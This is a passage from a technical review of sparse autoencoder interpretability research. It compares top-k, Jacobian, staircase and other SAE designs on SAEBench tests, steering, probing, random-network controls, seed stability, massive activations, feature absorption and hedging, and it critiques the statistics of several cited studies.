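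Good reconstruction did not reliably predict good results on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed less accurately than top-k and BatchTopK SAEs, but at an L0 between 40 and 200 they did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption and the removal of spurious correlations. P-annealing SAEs had worse reconstructions than gated SAEs but less absorption. L1 SAEs recovered the least loss, yet those with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 did best at sparse probing. Researchers choosing a design by reconstruction error alone would have picked BatchTopK and missed designs that did better at several practical tasks.

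Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and automated interpretability scores, but for most designs they also increased absorption and made spurious correlations harder to remove. Karvonen and colleagues suspect feature splitting, because when an SAE divides a concept among many latents, deleting a fixed number of them removes less of the concept. Performance still declined as dictionaries grew when they deleted more latents, up to 500. Matryoshka SAEs avoided most of this decline and generally got better at removing spurious correlations as they grew.

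This matters for staircase SAEs because their dictionaries grow from layer to layer, so absorption could increase in later layers. That would work against their purpose of removing needless edges. But reusing old latents might discourage splitting, as the nested groups of a Matryoshka SAE seem to do. Running the absorption test at several positions would show which effect is larger.

The choice of $k$ also involves a trade-off for Jacobian SAEs, because a higher $k$ separates concepts better but would allow many more edges per token. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with more active latents had less absorption and did better on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation. They recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, while Farnik and colleagues used 32.

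The results also depended on the language model. Matryoshka SAEs were clearly better at removing spurious correlations in Gemma-2-2B but had no advantage in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think that small models represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. The comparison of staircase and top-k latents used GPT-2 Small, which is even smaller. A tie between two designs in such a model might therefore not hold in a larger one, at least on tests that rely on such concepts.

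### Interpretability and steering

Many researchers want interpretable latents so that they can steer a model, which means changing its behaviour by adding a latent's direction to its activations. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models (with between 2 and 9 billion parameters), five designs (L1, gated, JumpReLU, top-k and BatchTopK) and six levels of sparsity.

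Each SAE got an interpretability score from SAEBench's automated test. For steering, the researchers changed the activations to

$$x + \alpha\, m_i\, d_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, $m_i$ is a typical scale for that latent, such as its largest activation, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They tried six strengths on five instructions and tested the best one on five others. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. A model that mentions cake in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores badly.

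The rank correlation between the two scores, Kendall's $\tau_b$, was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ties aside, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Two-thirds of the 4,005 pairs compare SAEs from different language models, which could have distorted the result, but the average correlation within a single model was similar, at 0.33.

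The correlation was 0.39 for the 18 top-k SAEs alone and −0.20 for gated SAEs, though there were so few gated SAEs that there may be no relationship. Sparsity seemed to matter more than architecture. The correlation was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, 0.18 at 160 and 320, and slightly negative at the two highest L0 levels. Interpretability scores may therefore be a reasonable guide to steering for very sparse SAEs, but there were only 15 SAEs at each L0 level.

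Wang and colleagues then looked for a better way to pick latents for steering. They amplify one latent and measure the change in

$$C = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top } n} \ln p_j ,$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ most likely next tokens and $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$. They keep the latents that change $C$ the most in either direction. Compared with the best earlier method, this improved steering scores by 52.5% on average. Among latents chosen this way, the correlation with interpretability disappeared.

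They interpret a lower $C$ as greater confidence, which is doubtful. If the probabilities of the top two tokens go from 50% and 30% to 90% and 5%, the prediction becomes more certain, but $C$ rises from 0.95 to 1.55. This doesn't affect which latents they choose, because that depends only on the size of the change in $C$.

The correlation is probably weak because the interpretability score depends on the inputs that activate a latent, while the steering score depends on what the latent's decoder direction does to the output. In the SAEs studied here, nothing in training requires a latent with a clear input pattern to have a strong effect on the output. Jacobian SAE training does take a latent's effects into account, but only those on the latents after the next feedforward layer, and the penalty weakens most of them.

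### Probing and simpler alternatives

Even useful latents may be no better than simpler tools. Fillingham and colleagues acknowledge this concern and cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 study of probing by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues. In probing, researchers train a classifier on a model's activations to detect a property of the text. The study tested cases with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. SAE latents could plausibly help most in these cases, because a classifier could rely on a few meaningful latents instead of learning a direction from scratch.

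Classifiers that used SAE latents sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods and choosing among them all brought no consistent improvement. Simple methods without SAEs also gave similar results to SAEs in finding spurious correlations and flaws in datasets.

SAEBench, which came out soon afterwards, reports a more favourable result, but against a much weaker baseline. All its SAEs clearly beat classifiers limited to the same number of individual residual-stream entries, which had an accuracy of 65% in Gemma-2-2B. An ordinary classifier can combine all the entries. The two studies are compatible if a single latent summarises a concept better than a single residual-stream entry does, while a classifier with access to the full activations does not need latents. Karvonen and colleagues also report that other methods outperform SAEs on several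 SAEBench tasks, which they keep to compare SAEs with each other.

The later results described here have not overturned this conclusion. Classifiers trained on labelled data also beat SAE latents on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data (2026). In Li and Subramani's circuit study, latents separated tasks about as well as neurons, which require no extra training. The case for SAEs is stronger when researchers don't know what to look for, because a classifier needs labels for a concept someone has already named. None of these tests measures how well SAEs help people discover new concepts.

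### Comparisons that are still missing

No published test appears to compare Jacobian and staircase SAEs directly in a real language model. The SCALAR paper includes both, but its tests on GPT-2 Small cover only top-k and staircase SAEs. The table lists where each design has results.

| Test | Top-k | Jacobian | Staircase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight measures in SAEBench | Yes | No | No |
| Steering with 90 SAEs | Yes | No | No |
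| Fuzzing in Pythia models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share of large Jacobian entries in Pythia models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blinded comparison in GPT-2 Small | Yes | No | Yes |
| SCALAR score in GPT-2 Small | Yes | No | Yes |

Top-k is the only design with results in every row. Jacobian and staircase latents each tied with top-k on interpretability, but this does not show that the two are equally interpretable, because the ties come from different models, layers and methods. Fuzzing measures how well a description predicts activity, while the blinded study recorded which of two latents people preferred.

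SAEBench's published comparison also omits two other weight-shared designs, multi-layer SAEs and crosscoders, so researchers can't tell whether sharing a dictionary across layers increases or reduces absorption.

A staircase SAE would be fairly easy to add to SAEBench, which evaluates one SAE at a time on the residual stream, because each position of a trained staircase SAE is an ordinary encoder and decoder. Jacobian SAEs would need more work, since Farnik and colleagues train them on the inputs and outputs of a feedforward layer. A fair test would also need top-k SAEs trained on the same activations, with the same $k$ and dictionary size.

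## Controls: random networks, random dictionaries and repeated runs

Jacobian and staircase SAEs each tied with top-k on interpretability, but a tie means little if an SAE can score well without finding anything the network has learned. To check for this, researchers train SAEs on a network with random weights, which shows how much of a score comes from the text and the architecture alone. They also leave part of an SAE random to see how well a large dictionary does without learning that part. Repeating the training or the scoring shows how much of a difference between scores is due to chance.

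### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained top-k SAEs with $k = 32$ on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replace every weight matrix
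- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output) left in place
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with a fresh random vector for each token every time it occurs

The last version is a negative control. A word has no consistent vector there, so descriptions of the latents should predict nothing.

Heap and colleagues used fuzzing to score 100 latents from each SAE. The score is the chance that the judge ranks a correctly highlighted example above an incorrectly highlighted one, so guessing gives 0.5. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the negative control stayed near 0.5. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for trained and random models.

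The gap was wider in small models, and the random versions of Pythia-70M scored relatively low. Bricken and colleagues had also found that such scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. A researcher who checked the score only in a very small model would trust it too much in a larger one.

A random network can score well because it still gives each token its own vector. A latent that fires only on the word "party" is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing about parties. Heap and colleagues suggest either that text already contains sparse features, which random layers preserve, or that random layers make activations sparser. Their small artificial examples show that both are possible, but not which one explains the result.

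The latents did differ in another way. If $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of a latent's total activation in its strongest examples, the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

is 0 for a latent that fires on a single token and about 2.1 for one that fires equally on eight. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In random models it was mostly lower and did not rise in the same way. High entropy alone doesn't show abstraction, because the negative control had high entropy too.

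Given these results, the similar fuzzing scores of Jacobian and ordinary SAEs are weaker evidence that their latents are equally interpretable. Both may have scored well largely because many of their latents respond to particular tokens. If so, we could learn little from the test about more abstract latents.

### Jacobians in trained and random networks

Farnik and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the random-network study, made the same kind of comparison with Jacobian SAEs. They found that the Jacobians were much sparser in a trained transformer than in one with re-initialised weights, but call this finding preliminary.

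The result rules out the possibility that the penalty can make any feedforward layer look equally sparse. It also gives Jacobian sparsity an advantage over fuzzing scores, which hardly change with training in large models. The formula for the Jacobian suggests why the penalty would work less well on a random layer. Each entry is a sum over all the layer's neurons. In a random layer, the sum has thousands of unrelated terms, so most entries should not be close to zero, and no choice of dictionary is likely to cancel them all.

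However, a sparser Jacobian doesn't show that the remaining edges are the right ones. The trained layer's Jacobian could be sparser just because fewer neurons are active, even if the dictionaries haven't found the layer's units of computation. Inactive neurons have slopes $\phi'(h)$ near zero, so they contribute almost nothing to any entry. A random layer with the same share of active neurons would be a stricter control.

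Farnik and colleagues also suggest that Jacobian SAEs may be better than ordinary SAEs for studying learned computation. If they are, the Jacobian penalty should add more sparsity in the trained network than in the random one. If ordinary SAEs showed the same gap between the two networks, the gap would come from the networks rather than the penalty.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made part of the SAE random instead. They used three baselines:

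- **Frozen decoder:** The decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder and the biases learn.
- **Frozen encoder:** The encoder rows stay random, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** Each decoder direction can move, but its cosine with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

The SAEs were trained on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 and 131,072 latents. The table gives average scores over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probing columns give accuracy with one latent and with five. Causal editing is SAEBench's RAVEL test.

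| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every measure. The probing score of 0.69 in their abstract comes from the frozen decoder, and the editing score of 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. In their tests across all three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds, the tests could miss real differences, so the other 19 comparisons don't show that the baselines perform as well as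 trained SAEs.

They did not run these tests on probing with five latents, where the gaps are larger. The same test shows that even the best baseline in the table, at 0.797, is significantly worse than the trained SAE.

The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random, because a cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to about 37 degrees from its start. Training sets the part at right angles to the starting direction, which can have a length of up to 0.6. A latent can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any direction, whereas a random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. Their calculation rules out close matches but not useful partial ones. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduced the learned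 part to a length of at most about 0.31, yet the editing score fell only to 0.681, so the freedom to turn doesn't fully explain the score.

Editing scores at the other two layers are hard to interpret because they are all close to 0.5. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing would get about 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen baseline scored 0.485 on editing even though it explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing. The fully trained SAE of the same design scored only 0.527, so a baseline can hardly fall far behind it on this test.

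The interpretability result depends on whether the encoder or the decoder stays random. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90, but both have trained encoders, which determine when each latent fires. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. That is still surprisingly many for random encoder rows, and it fits the finding that random networks also produce describable latents.

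Plain top-k gave the same overall pattern at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues infer that top-k found true features in artificial data only because that setting was simple. The inference is weak, because they also argue that these tests can't show whether an SAE has found true features. If so, the tests can't show that top-k failed to find them in Gemma either.

They also ran plain top-k on SynthSAEBench, the larger artificial dataset with correlated features, and measured the average cosine between each true feature and its nearest latent. With $k = 20$, top-k reached 0.644, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reached 0.309 to 0.441. With $k = 100$, top-k reached 0.825 and the others at most 0.499. Top-k's advantage therefore extends beyond the simplest artificial data. However, other researchers have trained SAEs of the competing designs that match the true features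 better than these did, so training settings or the exact measure may account for part of the lead.

### Damaged and perfect SAEs

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, by David Chanin, checks the scores from six SAEBench tests, including a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin took a trained JumpReLU SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 latents and made two damaged versions. In one, he shuffled the decoder directions, so each latent fired as before but wrote another latent's direction. In the other, he randomized the weights and set a threshold that kept L0 the same.

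| Test | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random, same L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, 113-dataset version | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The random SAE scored below the trained one on all six tests, though the gap on targeted probe perturbation was slightly too small to be reliable with three scoring runs. The frozen baselines did better than the random SAE because training could still adjust half of each frozen SAE. On sparse probing, where guessing gives 0.5, the random SAE still had 68% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

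Shuffling the decoder had no effect on probing or automated interpretability, because those tests use only the encoder. A frozen decoder is therefore a weak control for them. For the same reason, a Jacobian or staircase SAE with badly wrong decoder directions could still score as well as a top-k SAE on fuzzing.

Chanin then used SynthSAEBench, where he could check scores against the true features. He trained 35 SAEs, using five designs (L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit) at seven levels of L0. He also built a perfect SAE from the true directions and strengths of the 4,096 most common features. The results do not cover plain top-k, Jacobian or staircase designs.

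Sparse probing agreed best with the ground truth. With 16 latents, the rank correlation between probing accuracy and how well the latents' directions matched true features was 0.49 for single features and 0.87 for combinations of features. For single features, nearly every trained SAE had a probing accuracy close to the maximum, above 0.99, while their true match scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

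The other two tests did badly. At the usual setting of ten deleted latents, targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of −0.03 with the truth. Spurious correlation removal had a correlation of 0.65 at that setting but ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 deleted latents, its correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores.

These failures make some SAEBench results for language models weaker evidence about the quality of latents. The affected results are Matryoshka SAEs' advantage at removing spurious correlations, the decline of other designs on that test as dictionaries grow, and the benefit of a higher L0 for targeted probe perturbation. Chanin did not audit the absorption test, so the failures don't change the results on absorption.

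### Which tests can tell designs apart

A useful test's scores should differ more between SAEs than they fluctuate during training. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B (BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each with $k = 50$ and $k = 100$) and scored them at 28 points in training. He then divided the spread between their average scores by the typical fluctuation between checkpoints, so a useful test should have a ratio above 1.

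| Test | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 14.2 |
| Probing, 113-dataset version | 5.4 to 6.6 |
| Sparse probing, original version | 2.8 to 4.2 |
| RAVEL | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 |

Reconstruction error separates designs best, but it also most often fails to match the quality of the latents. Of the tests of latents, the 113-dataset version of probing does best. Automated interpretability, the main basis for comparing Jacobian with ordinary SAEs, has the lowest ratio in the table, though targeted probe perturbation does worse at its usual setting. Spurious correlation removal had moderate ratios at some settings, but at the usual one both BatchTopK SAEs scored worse as training went on, so a test can separate SAEs consistently and still rank them in the wrong order.

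Smaller changes were much harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. For each of 34 scores, he worked out how much of the variation came from the variant, the seed and the point in training. Only seven scores clearly reflected the variant: four reconstruction measures, two versions of the 113-dataset probing test and RAVEL. For the original sparse probing test with one latent, 71% of the variation came from the training seed and 5% from the variant, and a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds.

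### Whether the same latents return

Changing the training seed changes an SAE's latents as well as its scores. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports Paulo and Belrose's finding that two SAEs trained on the same Llama-3-8B data with different seeds shared only about 30% of their latents. In several models, Delisle and Tan found that the most important latents were less likely than others to be shared across seeds.

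They trained top-k SAEs with $k = 64$ at the middle layer of ten language models, and counted a latent as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a latent in another run. They ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In five models, including GPT-2, only 5% to 11% of the top 50 latents were shared on average, compared with 47% to 63% of the whole dictionary.

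The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few tokens. Because of them, a single direction can account for nearly all the variance. Top-k has no preference between different ways of rebuilding that direction. Suppose the direction is $v$, its strength is $s$, and $u$ is any perpendicular unit vector. One latent along $v$ can reconstruct it, but so can two latents, because

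$$s\,v = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{v + u}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{s}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{v - u}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

The $u$ parts cancel, so each run can learn a different $u$. Deleting one of the two latents leaves the other's $u$ part uncancelled, which adds a large error in an unrelated direction and makes both latents look important. In four models where Delisle and Tan tested this, removing only the parts outside the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage.

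An L1 penalty removes the tie. The single latent costs $s$, while the pair costs $\sqrt{2}\,s$. SAEs trained with such a penalty did share nearly all their top latents:

| Model | Variance in one direction | Top-k | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 56% | 62% | 61% | 99% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 10% | 14% | 12% | 86% | 98.5% |
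| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 80.5% | 72.5% | 76% | 79% | 97% |

Top-k SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds shared 6.4% of their top 50 latents. Adding an L1 penalty raised this to 94.9%, while L0 and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. One of the main attractions of top-k is that it avoids shrinkage by not penalizing activation strength, but here the lack of a penalty makes the most important latents depend on the seed.

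Delisle and Tan also found a fix that works without changing the top-k rule, which is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised sharing among the top 50 latents to between 73% and 99.5%. Sharing across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain the instability of the top latents but not of the rest.

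Massive activations can also make reconstructions look better than they are. If a share $w$ of the variance lies in one direction, and the SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, then the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w)$ times the reported unexplained fraction. This factor is about 4.6 in Gemma-2-2B and about 890 in Qwen-2.5-7B, where SAEs that explained 99.96% of the total variance missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

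GPT-2 and the Pythia models, on which researchers have tested staircase and Jacobian SAEs, are among the most affected. Delisle and Tan tested neither design, but staircase SAEs use top-k on the residual stream, so they could well have the same problem, and it might distort rankings of their edges. It is less certain that Jacobian SAEs have it, because they encode a feedforward layer's input and output. Their penalty applies to derivatives and not to latent strengths, so it does not directly favour the single latent.

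### How large a difference is detectable

To measure how much an SAE's score varies between scoring runs, Chanin scored one public SAE five times with different random seeds. If the standard deviation of those scores is $s$, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about $3.93\,s$ for the difference to be reliable at the usual 95% level. This threshold accounts only for noise in the scoring. Averaging several runs lowers it, though by less than the paper states. The paper's formula gives about $2.3\,s$ for three runs and $1.5\,s$ for five, not the printed $1.6\,s$ and $1.0\,s$.

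Differences between training runs raise the threshold further. The last column below applies the three-run formula to the spread Korznikov and colleagues found over three seeds for fully trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. Both columns are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Measure | Scoring noise only, one run each | Three seeds of each design |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | not given | 0.002 |
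| Probing, one latent | 0.035 | 0.065 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.012 | 0.06 |
| RAVEL | 0.004 | 0.11 |
| Automated interpretability, 1,000 latents | 0.016 | not given |

Explained variance can therefore distinguish designs that differ by a fraction of a percentage point, while a probing test with one latent is enough only when the gap is six or seven points. For interpretability scores, the gap required also depends on how many latents the researcher samples. With 200 latents, Chanin's scores for a trained SAE had a standard deviation of about 0.010, so the measured gap of 0.02 between the soft-frozen and trained SAEs could be noise, but the true gap could also be larger.

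BatchTopK and JumpReLU differed by 0.017 on probing with one latent. If that difference is real, confirming it would take more than 20 training runs of each design, given the observed spread. Korznikov and colleagues report about 12 hours per run on one GPU, so this single comparison would take roughly 500 GPU-hours. The published comparisons of Jacobian and staircase SAEs with top-k would need their own repeated runs, because the spread of probing results can't be used to infer the spread of SCALAR scores or Jacobian sparsity.

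## Tests run in both a toy setting and a language model

The most direct way to check whether a toy result holds in a larger model is to repeat the test there. Fillingham and colleagues did this for staircase SAEs, using GPT-2 Small. Other researchers have used artificial features to predict an effect, then looked for it in a language model.

### Staircase SAEs in GPT-2 Small

Fillingham's team trained top-k and staircase SAE pairs on the residual stream before and after the feedforward layers in blocks 1, 6 and 11. They report that staircase SAEs improved the relative SCALAR score by 38.7%, and take this as evidence that their toy findings generalise. The absolute scores, which are in an appendix and are given in millions in the table, got worse in all three layers.

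| Layer | Top-k | Staircase | Change in absolute score | Change in relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.13 | 6.48 | +5.7% | −47.1% |
| 6 | 8.25 | 8.97 | +8.7% | −45.6% |
| 11 | 6.62 | 10.30 | +55.6% | −22.2% |
| Total | 21.00 | 25.75 | +22.6% | −38.7% |

The last column adds no information to the one before it. As in the Shakespeare model, a staircase pair around one feedforward block has twice as many possible edges as a top-k pair, so the relative improvement is

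$$1 - \frac{1.226}{2} = 0.387 .$$

Division alone would have given 50%, so the published 38.7% reflects worse absolute scores.

In the Shakespeare model, the corrected total for the same comparison was 3% better than top-k's, but all of that gain came from block 0. In blocks 1 to 3 together, the staircase score was 7% worse. It was also about 7% worse in layers 1 and 6 of GPT-2 Small together, so the small disadvantage after the first block roughly carried over. Nobody has tested whether the gain in the first block also carries over, because the GPT-2 comparison leaves out layer 0.

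Nothing like the large deterioration at layer 11 occurred in the Shakespeare model, where the last block was only 10% worse. One possible reason is that GPT-2's last feedforward layer changes the residual stream more than earlier ones do, so weights shared by both positions fit each of them less well. One could check this by comparing the two designs' reconstruction errors at that layer, but Fillingham and colleagues don't report them.

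### How much of the curve the GPT-2 test covers

Each top-k dictionary in the GPT-2 test has 24,576 latents, so a pair has about 604 million possible edges, and a staircase pair has about 1.2 billion. Fillingham and colleagues measured the damage with at most one million edges in place, which is 0.17% of the top-k total and 0.08% of the staircase total. In the Shakespeare model, 0.17% of the possible edges would be about 430, but the curves there continue to 262,144, so the two tests cover almost entirely different parts of the curve despite having the same name.

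The method's running time explains the limit, because every edge count requires a separate run for each later latent. Scoring one pair in the Shakespeare model took about 100 minutes on a desktop computer, with 50 prompts and 35 edge counts. The GPT-2 dictionaries are 48 times as large, and the model between them is much wider. Fillingham and colleagues therefore used three prompts and only a few edge counts.

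The model was badly damaged in this range. Each score is an area, clearly measured over the number of edges rather than its logarithm, because otherwise it could not reach the millions. Dividing a score by the range of one million edges gives the average KL divergence, so the table's figures, which are in millions, are also averages in nats (the unit of divergence with natural logarithms). These averages run from 6.1 to 10.3, while those for the same comparison in the Shakespeare model were between 0.2 and 1.0.

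GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence equal to $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$ nats minus the average entropy of GPT-2's own predictions. If that entropy is about 3 nats, as GPT-2's usual loss on web text suggests, uniform guessing would score about 7.8. Three of the six averages in the table are higher than that. At these edge counts the model had lost nearly all its ability to predict text, so the comparison shows only which design does slightly less damage, not which needs fewer edges to keep the model working.

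The choice of edge counts also makes the scores fragile. Fillingham and colleagues give the counts as 1, 100 and so on up to a million. If each count was 100 times the one before, 99% of the area lies between the last two points, and the score is almost exactly the average of the divergences at 10,000 and one million edges. If they used every power of ten, the last two points still determine 90% of the score. The ranking of edges is also rougher than in the Shakespeare model, since it uses fewer samples and fewer steps along each path. The stated errors of 1% to 2% don't cover differences between training runs, so the deficits at layers 1 and 6 might not reappear if the training were repeated, though the one at layer 11 probably would.

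The GPT-2 test includes neither Jacobian SAEs nor pairs around whole transformer blocks. The missing block pairs matter because staircase SAEs did worst on them in the Shakespeare model, with a total 64% higher than top-k's. The test also doesn't show how a staircase would do over all 12 layers of GPT-2, because its pairs share weights across only one feedforward layer.

### Jacobian SAEs in Pythia and in the Shakespeare model

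The encouraging results for Jacobian SAEs come from the larger models. In Pythia, Farnik and colleagues found far fewer large Jacobian entries than with ordinary SAEs, and reconstruction was only slightly worse. In the Shakespeare model, Jacobian SAEs beat top-k SAEs in two of the four blocks, and their corrected total was only 1% better.

Much of this difference comes from what the researchers measured. Farnik's team counted Jacobian entries above a threshold, while a SCALAR score also includes the damage from poor reconstruction. When Fillingham and colleagues excluded that damage, strong penalties gave much better scores than top-k in the first three blocks. The penalty therefore made connections sparser in both settings, but nobody has measured SCALAR scores in Pythia.

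The choice of layers also makes the results look more different than they are. The main examples from Pythia are layer 3 of 6, layer 7 of 12 and layer 15 of 24, all near the middle of their models. The middle two blocks are also where Jacobian SAEs did better in the Shakespeare model. Farnik and colleagues say that their other experiments, which include more layers, gave qualitatively the same findings, but those experiments also rely on counts of Jacobian entries. Everything they report would be compatible with Jacobian SAEs doing worse on the SCALAR measure in the first and last layers.

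The effect of the skip connection is harder to determine. Neither set of reported results has a skip connection between the two SAEs. However, Fillingham and colleagues say they derived a Jacobian that includes the skip connection and used it in training. They don't say whether they used it for the reported pairs, which are on the input and output of the feedforward layer alone. If they did, the penalty acted partly on a path that the score leaves out, which would have weakened the Jacobian SAEs.

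Size could matter because unrelated latents overlap more in a narrow network. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.125 in the Shakespeare model's 64 dimensions, compared with 0.03 in the 1,024 dimensions of Pythia-410M. The greater overlap should make it harder to find dictionaries with many near-zero Jacobian entries. The Shakespeare model's dictionaries also have only 8 latents per dimension, compared with 64 for Pythia-410M, which leaves far fewer directions to choose from during training.

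Alternatively, the Shakespeare model may have learned less structure for the penalty to reveal. Farnik and colleagues report that with ordinary SAEs, the Jacobian was only somewhat sparser in a trained network than in a random one, but that switching to Jacobian SAEs increased sparsity much more in the trained network. If this benefit grows with what a network has learned, a model trained for five minutes on a small text could fall between the two. One could test this on saved copies of a Pythia model from different stages of training, which would hold size and architecture fixed.

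Poor tuning explains less, because although it may account for the loss in block 0, every tested penalty weight in block 3 did worse than top-k, whether or not the score included reconstruction damage. The most useful next experiment would apply both measures to the same SAEs, by counting large Jacobian entries in the Shakespeare model and cutting edges in Pythia-70M.

### Absorption: from four features to Gemma

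Feature absorption is the clearest case of a prediction from a toy model that held in a language model. Chanin and colleagues produced it with four artificial features and found it in every language-model SAE they tested.

The effect carried over because it follows from the training loss. An L1 penalty rewards using one latent where two would be correct, and top-k creates the same incentive by limiting the number of active latents. Suppose $k = 2$, and an input contains "starts with S", "short" and a third feature, all with perpendicular directions and strength 1. If the first two features use separate latents, the reconstruction misses the third and has a squared error of 1. If a single latent represents the first two, the other can represent the third, and the error falls to zero. This argument holds for any number of features and any source of activations, as long as some features imply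 others, as they do in ordinary language.

By the same argument, absorption should also become less common as $k$ rises, because saving one of the $k$ active latents then matters less. The SAEBench results of Karvonen and colleagues are consistent with this. The four-feature experiment could not show how often absorption happens in a real model. To measure that, the researchers needed the language model and a property with known labels, the first letter of each word.

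### Hedging: when correlated features mix

A related effect, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named feature hedging in 2025, occurs when an SAE has too few latents for the features in the data. If the SAE can't represent a feature separately, it adds part of that feature to the latents of correlated features, because this lowers the reconstruction error.

Suppose features 0 and 1 have perpendicular directions $f_0$ and $f_1$, strength 1 and a frequency of 40% each. Feature 0 has no latent, and latent 1 fires at strength 1 exactly when feature 1 is present. The decoder direction with the lowest average squared error is then

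$$d_1 = f_1 + \gamma f_0, \qquad \gamma = P(0 \mid 1) - P(0 \mid \text{not } 1),$$

where $P(0 \mid 1)$ is the probability that feature 0 is present when feature 1 is. The decoder bias covers the average presence of feature 0 on the other inputs. If the two probabilities are 60% and about 27%, $\gamma$ is 0.33. The latent now points partly towards a feature it isn't meant to represent, and the error from the missing feature is 11% lower than if the latent had stayed clean. If the features tend to exclude each other, $\gamma$ is negative. Only when they are independent is it zero.

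Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed that the same thing happens in an SAE with enough latents if its L0 is too low. Such an SAE has a latent for every feature, but the low L0 keeps some latents inactive on inputs where they should be active. Their smallest experiment had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each was present 40% of the time, so the true L0, the average number of features present, was 2. Feature 0 was positively correlated with the other four, which were otherwise independent of each other.

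A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. The researchers then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, so that any change would have to come from the loss. The latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up a positive component of feature 0, but no component of one another. When the researchers reversed the correlations, the same latents picked up a negative component of feature 0. Both results match the sign of $\gamma$ in the formula above. The researchers suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter, because the two topics rarely occur together.

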